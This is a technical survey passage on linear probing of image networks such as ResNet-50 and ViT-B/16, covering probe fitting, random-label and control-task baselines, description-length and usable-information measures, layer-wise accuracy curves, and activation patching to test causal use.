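Yu and Park fit their ImageNet probes this way, with ten training images per class (10,000 in total) and λ = 0.1, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. Raghu and colleagues had used the same method earlier. The method needs no learning rate, stopping rule or starting weights, so it suits studies that fit hundreds of probes, such as one for each token at each layer.

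The right λ still depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by c has the same effect as replacing λ with λ/c². With 10,000 images and features of variance 1, the diagonal entries of XᵀX are around 10,000, and a λ of 0.1 hardly matters. If the features have a standard deviation of 0.001, the entries are around 0.01, and the same λ is ten times larger than they are. The same λ therefore regularises all layers equally only if their features have similar scales.

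Squared error penalizes the correct class's score for exceeding its target. If the target is 1, a score of 3 gives an error of (3 − 1)² = 4, the same as a score of −1. Cross-entropy always decreases as the correct class's lead grows, and it produces probabilities, which any measurement in bits requires.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier fit with cross-entropy. If the probe can separate the training images perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. Without a weight penalty, the result depends on when training stops. Wu and colleagues used no penalty and selected the epoch instead. Their four final probes did best after 17, 54, 57 and 58 of the 60 epochs, so longer training might have raised the last three scores a little.

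A ridge probe with ten images per class and a logistic probe on the full training set also measure somewhat different things. The ridge probe gives higher scores to layers from which a classifier can learn the classes with few examples. If its accuracy on one layer is compared with the logistic probe's accuracy on another, a difference could come from the layers or from the methods.

### When a probe can fit any labels

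Given enough features, a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Take 10,000 training images and the flattened last feature map of ResNet-50, with 100,352 features. If the 10,000 vectors are linearly independent, as they generally are with so many features, the weights

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

give XW = Y exactly, whatever Y contains. The probe reaches 100% on the training images even with random labels.

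Averaging over positions leaves 2,048 features. When images are randomly labeled with one of two classes, a linear classifier can usually separate up to about twice as many images as it has features. The limit here is roughly 4,100 images, so the probe cannot fit all 10,000.

The limit is looser when there are many classes. Suppose the 10,000 images have 1,000 random labels, ten images to each, and the features are independent with variance 1. Let the weights for each class be the sum of its ten feature vectors. An image then scores about 2,048 for its own class, while its scores for the other classes average near zero with a standard deviation of 143. A probe can therefore memorise every label even from the averaged features. Real features are correlated, which makes memorising harder, so fitting a probe to random labels is a safer check than counting features.

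The random-label check has to use training accuracy, because no probe can predict random labels better than chance on new images. If a probe can memorise random labels, its training accuracy on the real labels is not evidence about the layer. Its test accuracy is still meaningful, but overfitting may have lowered it, and by more in a layer with more features. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio limited overfitting by stopping each probe's training early, using 10,000 validation images to decide when.

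### Chance, pixels and untrained networks

The lowest baseline is chance. With equally common classes this is one divided by their number, and otherwise it is usually the share of the most common class. Theodoridis and colleagues had some tasks with two classes and others with five, so they rescaled accuracy as

a′ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the measured accuracy and c is chance, and set negative values to zero. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 with five classes but only 0.2 with two.

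A probe on raw pixels shows how much the network adds to its input. It should use the same readout as the other probes, or the comparison will be unfair. Alain and Bengio list an error of 99% for the input image in their ResNet-50 experiment. They averaged each channel over all positions, so this probe presumably received only the image's average red, green and blue values. Its accuracy of about 1% is still ten times the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

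In ViT-B/16, each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three color channels, or 768 numbers, the same as a token. Averaging the 196 raw patches therefore gives a pixel baseline with as many features as the averaged patch tokens.

An untrained network is a stricter baseline. It has the same architecture, readout and number of features, but random weights. On MNIST, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained convolutional network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Someone who probed only the trained network might have credited training with most of that improvement.

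Random weights help because of the nonlinear operations between them. A random linear map R alone doesn't help, since a probe on Rx computes W(Rx) + b, which is also a linear function of x. The rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, turns the random sums into new features, and a linear probe can use these to compute functions that it couldn't compute from the pixels. Alain and Bengio saw the largest drop in error at the first rectifier.

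MNIST is an easy dataset, and random features should help much less with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But the baseline still matters for simple properties such as color, brightness or position, because an untrained network can preserve them from the pixels. In an untrained vision transformer, the attention weights are usually almost equal, so even the classification token collects a rough average of the image. The baseline's accuracy may vary with the random weights, so it is worth averaging over several sets.

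### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech in English text. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and using that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Because words recur, the probe can succeed on new sentences, which it could not do if every occurrence had its own random label.

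They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random tags. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, including probes they restricted to improve selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
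| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, which is a good reason to use linear probes, at least on this task. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, did not reliably improve it, although it was then the most popular way to regularise a probe.

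Two layers can rank in the opposite order by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, slightly below the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to decode there. A weakness of selectivity is that it rises whenever words become harder to identify, even if the layer encodes grammar no better.

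*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes control tasks on similar grounds. It probes a language model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. If that were true, the probe should succeed whatever representation it received. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task only memorises.

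*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the method to parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Position is the likely shortcut for these probes, because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by decoding position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All fifty probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

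A probe on patch tokens could use the same two controls, with positions in the image instead of positions in the text. For labels of whole images, the replacement for the word is less obvious, because each photograph appears only once. If the label follows from the object's class, the class can replace the word. For example, if the question is whether a layer separates living things from artefacts, a control would assign each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of two groups at random and give all photographs of a class the same label.

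A linear probe on ViT-B/16 might do very well on this control. The probe reads 768 features, and 1,000 classes are fewer than twice that, so if the photographs of each class form a tight cluster, it can separate most arbitrary groupings of the clusters. A high score for living things would then be weak evidence that the layer encodes life as such. A random grouping cannot carry over to new classes, but a feature that living things share should, so testing on classes absent from training is more informative.

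### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In its setup, one person knows the labels and must send them to another who has only the activations. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the message needs, because sending a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gives it probability p. The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

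In the online version, the sender splits the labels into blocks. The first block, with t₁ labels from K classes, costs log₂ K bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, train again on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A layer gets a short code if a probe can learn from it with few examples.

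The variational version pays for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that both people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how many bits it takes to get from α to β. Weights that don't have to be precise need few bits.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on the part-of-speech task with a probe that has two hidden layers. The code lengths in the table are for the online version, in thousands of bits.

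| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, which would make its selectivity negative. This layer represents each word without its context, which is enough to predict the random tags but not the real tags of words like "love", which depend on context. The code for the real tags was still much shorter, presumably because they follow patterns that many words share, while the probe has to learn each random tag separately. The variational code gave the same ranking, and Voita and Titov report that code lengths were stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not.

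The method is easy to apply to images because nothing in it depends on words. With Voita and Titov's proportions, the first block of ImageNet would contain 0.1% of the labels, about 1,281, and take 12,800 bits to encode. Encoding the rest would require ten ordinary probes on stored features. The first probe would have only about one training image per class, so without strong regularisation it could assign high probability to wrong classes and use more bits than guessing. A layer with many features may also get a longer code because its probe needs more examples. This makes the measure useful for comparing the stages of a ResNet, but it also means that the measure depends on the readout.

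### Accuracy, capacity and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines, but they prefer the most accurate probe to a weak one. In image networks, this preference would make comparing layers pointless. For example, the last three stages of ResNet-50 and its classifier together form a very accurate probe for the output of the first stage. With that probe, the first stage would score as well as the whole network.

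Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, avoids this by fixing the family of probes in advance, and it can be estimated from a linear probe's test loss. With 1,000 equally common classes, guessing with equal probabilities has a cross-entropy of log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits per image. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 2 bits on new images, the layer provides about 7.97 bits of linearly usable information. Software usually reports the loss in natural units (nats), and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The estimate can be too low if the probe was trained on too few images, and it can be negative if the probe often assigns high probability to the wrong class.

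Baseline comparisons can use the same units. In "Conditional probing", Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline combined with the layer's features, and measure what the layer adds by how much lower the second probe's loss is. For images, the baseline could be the averaged raw patches or the features of an untrained network. This seems better than subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the layer's, because the two accuracies can be equal even when the probes classify different images correctly.

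Usable information and description length can rank layers differently. Usable information is ideally defined with unlimited training data, whereas the online code, which measures description length, gets longer the more examples the probe needs before it predicts well. If probes on two layers have the same test loss after training on the full dataset, the online code will be shorter for the layer whose probe reached that loss with fewer examples.

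### Labels confounded with something easier

None of these checks detects when a label is correlated with something easier to decode. If 95% of the water birds in a dataset appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land, a probe that decodes only the background will be right 95% of the time, on both the training images and test images from the same source. It will probably beat a probe on the untrained network, and it will do far better than on random labels, because the layer does encode the background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but that conclusion would be wrong when labels are confounded in this way.

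Average pooling makes this shortcut more tempting, because the background usually covers more positions than the bird.

A test set with equal numbers of all four combinations removes the correlation between bird and background. The background probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on that set, and to 5% on a set with the original proportions reversed. Reporting each combination separately helps, since a probe that uses both cues may do well on average and still fail on most water birds photographed on land.

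A probe can score low on the balanced test even if the layer contains information about the bird. The background was enough to classify most of the training images, so training did little to make the probe use that information. If a new probe trained on balanced data succeeds on the balanced test, the bird is linearly decodable from the layer and the original probe had relied on the background.

To avoid such shortcuts, Theodoridis and colleagues used the simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one way, such as whether a pedestrian was present, how many there were or which way a bicycle was facing, so the label could not correlate with the street, the weather or the light. They also tested their probes for the presence and number of pedestrians on real photographs taken at similar distances. The probes did extremely well in most cases, which is good evidence that they had not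 learned a quirk of the simulator.

Even with such pairs, a probe could succeed by detecting any object at all, because the road in the training images contains either a pedestrian or nothing. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the weights of the pedestrian probe with those of a probe for traffic barrels. In most of the models, the two sets of weights were considerably more alike than those of probes for unrelated concepts. They regard this as evidence that the models represent presence in general. It is also a reason to add test images with a barrel in the pedestrian's place when testing whether a layer encodes pedestrians.

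## Reading probe accuracy across layers and comparing the two architectures

Researchers often plot probe accuracy against layer depth. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50, using probes to predict the ImageNet class from the output of each of its 16 residual blocks. The table lists the validation errors in block order.

| Stage | Error after each block |
|---|---|
| First | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| Second | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
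| Third | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| Fourth | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error rises only once, by one point. This regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, because the training loss applies only to the network's final output and doesn't directly train earlier layers to separate the classes. Skip connections may partly explain it, because each block adds an update to the features it receives and would have to overwrite class information to make the next probe much worse. But they can't be the whole reason, since the probes on Inception v3, which has no skip connections, also improved steadily with depth.

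The size of each change in probe accuracy is harder to interpret than its direction. The fourth stage raises accuracy by 10 points, from 59% to 69%, and the first by only 6, from 6% to 12%, but the first stage doubles accuracy while the fourth increases it by only a sixth. Cross-entropy in bits is a better scale for comparing blocks, because equal drops mean equal gains in usable information.

Such a curve can also reveal a fault in training. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, with 128 units each, to classify handwritten digits. They deliberately made it too deep to train in the usual way. Training succeeded after they added a skip connection around the first half. However, probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, even though its weights weren't zero. The training loss could not have revealed this, because the second half had learned the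 task without the first. Pooling could not have hidden a signal from the probes, because each layer's output is already a single vector of 128 numbers.

A layer where the skip connection rejoins the network can contain information about the digit that the layer just before it lacks. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the later layer also receives input through the skip connection. Similarly, the pooled vector at any layer of a network can contain information that the previous layer's pooled vector lacks, because it is computed from the previous layer's full activations.

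### Information gathered into a pooled vector

Let A be all the vectors of one layer, F the computation that produces the next layer, and R the readout. The probe on the first layer receives R(A), and the probe on the next receives R(F(A)). The second vector depends on all of A, including whatever R discarded from the first layer. The inequality therefore gives

I(Y; R(F(A))) ≤ I(Y; A)

but it sets no limit in terms of R(A). A classification token or a spatial average can gain information about the label from one layer to the next.

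A row of four positions with one channel is enough to show this. Two positions hold a 1 and two hold a 0, and the label records whether the two ones are neighbours, as they are in three of the six possible arrangements. The average is always ½, so no probe of any kind can predict the label from it. The next layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and does the same for the other two neighbouring pairs. If the ones are neighbours, one of the three results is 1 and the average is ⅓. Otherwise all three are 0. The average now determines the label, although the full map already did so in the previous layer.

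A rising curve can therefore mean that the network gathered information into the pooled vector, or that it made information already there linearly decodable. Training a small neural network on the same vectors helps distinguish the two. If the small network can decode the label from an early layer's vector and a linear probe can't, the information was there and later layers reformatted it. If both fail but a probe with access to every position succeeds, later layers probably gathered the information. Gathering and reformatting often happen together. The masked autoencoder in the earlier comparison is a likely case of gathering, since its linear probe improved much more over the later layers than its attentive probe did.

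The classification token of a supervised vision transformer changes most in the second half of the network. A steep late rise in its probe accuracy may therefore only reflect the point where the token collects the class information, which the patch tokens could have held several blocks earlier. Also plotting probe accuracy for the average of the patch tokens helps to reveal such a delay.

### Vision transformers and ResNets at equal relative depth

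Networks differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare them at equal relative depth. Block 12 of a 24-block transformer, for example, is at 50% depth. Raghu and colleagues compared several ResNets and vision transformers pre-trained on JFT-300M this way, using the same kind of ImageNet probes as in their comparison of readouts. In the intermediate layers, probes were much more accurate on the larger transformers than on the ResNets. Probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, led to the same conclusion.

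One plausible reason is that attention can connect distant parts of an image from the first block on, while a ResNet's receptive field grows gradually. In the early transformer blocks, some attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) focused on nearby patches, and others covered the whole image. The researchers grouped heads from the first block, from most local to most global, and measured each group's CKA similarity to early ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global, so the wider reach does produce different features.

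Pre-training data also had a large effect. Raghu and colleagues compared large transformers pre-trained on JFT-300M with the same designs pre-trained only on ImageNet. Even in the middle layers, probe accuracy was 30 percentage points higher for the JFT-300M models. The gap is especially striking because the probes tested for ImageNet classes, which the ImageNet-only models had been trained to recognise.

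ImageNet alone seems to have been too little data for transformers of this size. Their early heads did not learn to attend locally when trained only on ImageNet, whereas convolution builds locality into a ResNet. The amount of data mattered more for later layers. When a transformer was trained on only 3% of JFT-300M, its early layers closely resembled those of a model trained on the full dataset, but its later layers did not. A comparison using only ImageNet might therefore have been much less favorable to the transformers.

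Layers at the same relative depth can also be at different stages of the task. Measured by CKA, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet. A comparison at 50% depth therefore pairs a ResNet layer with a transformer layer well past the one it most resembles. Some of the transformer's lead may come from reaching a similar representation earlier in the network.

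### What to match before crediting the architecture

A difference between two curves is evidence about architecture only if the networks and probes are otherwise similar. The table lists the main things to match.

| Factor | Why it matters | A way to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Width | A longer vector gives a linear probe more freedom. | Project all vectors to the same length. |
| Resolution | A finer grid keeps small objects in separate vectors. | Use the same image size and similar grids. |
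| Native readout | Training may shape only the vectors that its loss uses. | Report each network's native readout and a shared one. |
| Pre-training data | Data alone made a 30-point difference between transformers. | Pre-train on the same images. |
| Objective | The loss affects which properties the network keeps. | Use the same loss and labels. |
| Model size | A larger network may learn better features whatever its design. | Compare models with similar parameter counts or computing costs. |

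Raghu and colleagues matched the pre-training data, but their correction for the ResNets' narrow early layers didn't match the width of the transformers. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 channels, while ViT-L/16 has 1,024 numbers per token, so the final width favored the ResNet. The transformers had the advantage in size, since ViT-H/14 has 632 million parameters, about 25 times as many as ResNet-50. Their larger ResNet, with 152 layers and doubled width, allowed a fairer comparison.

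The training objective can matter a great deal even when the architecture is fixed. The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* tested whether frozen ViT-B/16 models could match line drawings of the same kind of scene. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right category 97.9% of the time with DINOv3, but only 25.5% of the time with MAE. The two models also differ in data and training procedure, so this isn't a clean test of the objective. Still, the gap means that comparing a ResNet trained one way with a transformer trained another is weak evidence about how convolution and attention differ.

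### When a middle layer beats the last

The last layer is likely to give the highest probe accuracy when the probe's labels are the ones the network was trained on. For other labels, an earlier layer may do better. A classifier trained for a long time tends to compress each class's final features towards their mean, an effect known as neural collapse. If all pictures of dogs end up at nearly the same point, a probe on the last layer will be poor at distinguishing puppies from adult dogs, even if an earlier layer separated them well.

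Papers from 2025 disagreed about how often middle layers beat the last layer in vision models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues) found that they often did in language models, but among vision models only in autoregressive ones, which learn by predicting each part of an image from the parts before it. The last layer was best in standard vision transformers and DINOv2. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues) found the best features in the middle layers of contrastive models. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh) found a similar advantage for middle layers in ordinary vision transformers, especially under distribution shift.

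*Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Skean and colleagues had tested their vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of those models' pre-training data. Odonnat and colleagues probed the classification token of one ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on 11 other datasets. On photographs of flowers, accuracy stayed high in the last layers. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy speckle noise, it peaked earlier and then fell. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset, accuracy rose towards the last layer in every case.

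They concluded that distribution shift was the main cause of the decline. This is plausible, but fine-tuning both exposed the network to the new images and trained it on the labels that the probe would predict. Fine-tuning on the same images with unrelated labels would help separate these effects. The researchers also ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, as a rough measure of shift. However, accuracy can also be low because the images are difficult, as when heavy noise makes the object unrecognizable to any network.

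A much larger study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, followed in November. It reports nearly 90,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and over 54,000 on nine language models. For the vision models, the researchers averaged the patch tokens and left out the classification token. In one experiment, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the layer with the highest probe accuracy was earlier in the network, and its advantage over the final output was larger.

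This is better evidence that shift matters, because the labels stayed the same. But the growing lead is partly a ceiling effect, because the final output was right on at least 90% of the clean images in every model, which left little room for another layer to improve on it. The move to earlier layers is harder to explain this way.

The November study also reports a correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's difficulty and the gain from probing the best location in the network. It defines difficulty as the error of the final-output probe, averaged over models, and measures the gain against that same probe. A weak final-output probe raises both numbers, so we would expect some correlation even if difficulty had nothing to do with distribution shift.

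### Probing inside a transformer block

Most studies probe the vector that a block passes to the next one. Both papers by Odonnat and colleagues also probed the steps within a block. Suppose x is a token entering the block. After attention and the first addition, the token becomes u. The rest of the block computes

n = normalise(u)

f = W₁n + b₁

a = σ(f)

output = u + W₂a + b₂

where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. In ViT-L, x, u and n have 1,024 entries, while f and a have 4,096. Some of the larger models also multiply σ(f) by a second linear function of n.

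On the vision models, the activation a was the best vector to probe for 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, while the block's output was best for only 5.9%. This may be only because the activation gives the probe four times as many features.

To check this, Odonnat and colleagues compared it with f, which is equally wide. The table gives average accuracies over 18 datasets for the last block of the models with 307 million parameters.

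| Model | Block output | f, before the nonlinearity | a, after the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2, an autoregressive model | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The researchers conclude that width alone can't explain the activation's advantage. The comparison gives this only limited support, because f is a linear function of n, which has only 1,024 entries in ViT-L. Any linear probe on f is therefore also a linear probe on n, and the extra features in f don't let it represent anything new. Because of the nonlinearity, the activation a can have up to 4,096 independent features, so a linear probe on it can fit more functions than one on f, even though the two vectors are the same length.

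The result for f rules out weaker regularisation as the only reason the activations did better. All the probes used the same regularisation strength, which constrains a probe less when it has more standardised features. This applies to f as well, yet f did worse than the block's output. A stronger control would replace W₁ with a random matrix of the same size, apply σ to each token and average the results. If the learned activations still gave higher accuracy, the advantage would have to come from what the network learned. Reducing the activations to 1,024 features would be another useful test.

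The order of operations could also matter, because the block applies σ to each token before the researchers average the tokens. It can therefore combine features at one position, such as red and square, before pooling loses the pairing. But this can't be the only reason, because the March study used the classification token, which needs no averaging, and the activation still did best on most datasets with a strong shift. With speckle noise, it scored 63.4% at its best layer, against 59.8% for the best block output. The activation isn't a safe default for every task, though, since it scored 85.3% against 92.1% on CIFAR-10.

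In eight of the nine language models, the best vector was instead n, the normalised input to the feedforward network, usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. At 60% depth, n beat the final output by 2.4 points on average, while the block's output beat it by only about 0.5. Normalisation might explain the difference, since it keeps a few high-norm tokens from dominating the average, but width can't, because n is as long as the block's output. Normalising the block's output in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from scaling.

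### Gains selected on test accuracy

The largest gains in the November study come from a search. If acc(ℓ, m) is the test accuracy for output m of block ℓ, the best-location gain is

G = max acc(ℓ, m) − acc(final block output)

The researchers chose the location with the highest accuracy on the test images, which is why they call it an oracle. A 24-block model has 192 possible locations, and some will score high by luck. On DTD, a set of texture photographs with 1,880 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points. If all 192 locations were equally good and had independent errors, the best would still score about 2.5 points above a typical one by chance. The reported gains for the four models with 307 million parameters were between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

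Correlated errors and larger test sets both reduce this inflation. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple doodles with 34,500 test images, the same calculation gives 0.7 points, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 8.4 points, which is too large for chance to explain.

Probing a fixed location avoids a new search for each dataset. Odonnat and colleagues suggest the last block's activation for vision models. Probing it gave higher accuracy than probing the final output in 63.7% of the comparisons and, on average, captured 42% of the gain available from the best location. On the 307-million-parameter models, accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 for ViT. For ViT-B, however, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2%. They also chose this rule after seeing results on the same datasets, so it may work somewhat less well on new ones.

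### Combining layers

A probe can use all of a model's layers instead of just one. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) took the classification token and the patch average from every block, giving 24 vectors for a 12-block transformer. Their probe weights these vectors using a learned query and several attention heads, then passes the result to a linear classifier. They tested nine frozen models from the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP families on 20 datasets, and tuned the probes on validation images. On average, accuracy with every class weighted equally was 5.54 points higher than with a linear probe on the last block's classification token.

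The gain varied widely around the average, with 0.04 points on STL-10, where the baseline was already above 99%, and 27.25 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The results averaged over the datasets also show how much of the gain comes from the additional layers and how much from the more flexible readout.

| Input to the probe | Kind of probe | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, classification token and patch average | linear | 1.3 |
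| Last layer, classification token and patch average | attentive | 1.8 |
| All layers, classification tokens and patch averages | linear | 3.8 |
| Last layer, all tokens | attentive | 5.3 |
| All layers, classification tokens and patch averages | attentive | 5.5 |

With the same kind of attentive probe and the same two vectors per layer, adding the earlier layers raised the gain from 1.8 to 5.5 points. This increase is the best estimate of what those layers contribute. But attention over all tokens of the last layer did almost as well on average, so much of what the last classification token lacks is still available in the last layer's patch tokens.

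Attention over the last layer's tokens did better than combining layers at distinguishing car and aircraft models and at reading traffic signs, where small details matter. Combining layers was more reliable, with a median gain of 4.2 points compared with 1.8 for attention. In a further test on four datasets, a probe that used all tokens from four layers did better than either method, which suggests that summary vectors and the last layer each lose some information.

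This kind of probe is useful for getting good predictions from a frozen network. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues report in their July 2026 ICML slides, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, that it trained 36 times faster than fine-tuning. It is less suited to measuring linear decodability. For ten classes on ViT-B, it has 4.7 million parameters, compared with 7,690 for a linear probe on one token, and the weight it gives each layer depends on the image. A high score shows that the layers together contain useful information, but not which layers contain it.

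The attention weights suggest which layers hold the information the probe uses. The probe relied mostly on late layers for datasets close to the pre-training images, but gave more weight to patch averages from middle layers for EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. However, neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so the probe could often shift weight between them without losing accuracy. Separate probes on each layer give better evidence of where a property is decodable.

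### Artistic style and the shape of the curve

Ciernik and colleagues also trained such separate probes and found that the best depth depended on the task. On EuroSAT and on traffic signs, accuracy peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 12-block models. The general rise in accuracy with depth that Alain and Bengio found for object classes therefore does not predict which layers of a transformer best represent land use or the symbol on a sign.

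Artistic style is a useful test because a network trained to recognise objects might be expected to discard it. The University of Toronto researchers used an automatic method to render photographs of objects in many styles. At each layer of five ViT-B/16 models, they trained two linear maps on the same classification token, one for the object and one for the style. Each map turned the token's 768 numbers into 256. They then counted how often an image's nearest neighbour in each map's output space had the same label.

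Late classification tokens retrieved an image of the same style less than 1% of the time without the linear map and about 88% of the time with it. From a plot based on raw similarity, a reader would conclude that style had almost disappeared from the late layers, although a linear map could still recover it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a token is the sum of an object part of length 10 and a style part of length 1, at right angles to each other. Two images of the same object in unrelated styles then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, while two unrelated objects in the same style have a similarity of 1/101, or 0.01. An image's nearest neighbours will therefore almost always share its object. But a linear map that removes the object part makes style easy to retrieve.

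The trained map did not remove all information about the object. A larger share of its mistakes were images of the same object in a different style at deeper layers and with longer output vectors. Object information therefore seems to interfere more with style in the later layers, even though style remains decodable. The style-transfer method works partly by matching simple statistics of image features, so the map may have learned to recognise colors and textures more than artistic style.

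## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A linear map can recover artistic style from a late classification token, but this doesn't mean the network uses style to produce its output. The probe has its own trained weights, which may respond to a direction in the activations that later layers ignore. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish decodability from causal use. A probe measures a correlation between activations and labels. Testing for causal use requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

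### How information can be decodable but unused

ResNet-50's classifier computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 averaged features, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. These differences depend on at most 999 directions in the feature space, so the features can vary along at least 1,049 other directions without changing the network's prediction. A probe for brightness or style could use any of those other directions.

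The classification token of ViT-B/16 has only 768 numbers, so the same calculation doesn't guarantee any unused directions. But if the classifier receives only that token, the network doesn't use the final patch tokens, even though Ghiasi and colleagues found that the class can be decoded from them.

### Swapping, shuffling and removing activations

Activation patching swaps activations between two images:

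1. Run a source image through the network and store its activations at one layer.
2. Run a target image up to the same layer.
3. Replace part of the target's activations, such as one token, with the source's.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the result with the outputs for the two unmodified images.

If the network's output moves towards its output for the source image, the output depends on the swapped activations. The two images usually differ in only one respect, such as one object, which makes the result easier to interpret.

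Shuffling applies a similar swap to a whole batch. The experimenter runs a batch of, say, 128 images up to one layer, randomly shuffles their classification tokens among the images, and leaves the patch tokens in place. The remaining layers then process each image's patches, almost always with another image's classification token. If accuracy falls, the output depends on that token's content.

Removing a direction changes only the part of the activations that a probe uses. For a two-class probe with weight vector w, the experimenter replaces each activation vector h with

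h′ = h − (w·h)w/|w|²

Then w·h′ = 0, so the probe's score equals its bias for every image. In a convolutional feature map, the experimenter applies the formula to the vector x at each position:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (w·xᵢ)w/|w|²

A linear probe's score on the average equals the average of its scores at the N positions, so the removal also cancels the score on the averaged map:

w·x̄′ = (1/N) Σ w·xᵢ′ = 0

Subtracting (w·x̄)w/|w|² from every position would cancel this score too, but it would preserve the differences between positions, which later convolutions could still use.

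A probe with D classes can use up to D − 1 directions. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the directions can span all 768 dimensions of a ViT-B/16 token, in which case removing them would erase the whole token. Removing directions therefore works better for properties with few values, while patching and shuffling also work for object classes.

All three interventions can produce activations that no real image would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured such shifts for three common methods, including one that patches along a single direction. After a rectifier, every value in a feature map is zero or positive, but removing a direction can make some negative. Accuracy may then fall because the later layers cannot handle such inputs. Removing random directions for comparison helps estimate this general damage.

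### A vision transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a ViT-B/32 they had fine-tuned to count objects. They generated 1,000 images, each with one to ten black objects, either squares covering one patch or rectangles covering three. They trained the model on three quarters of the images and tested it on the rest, and it reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

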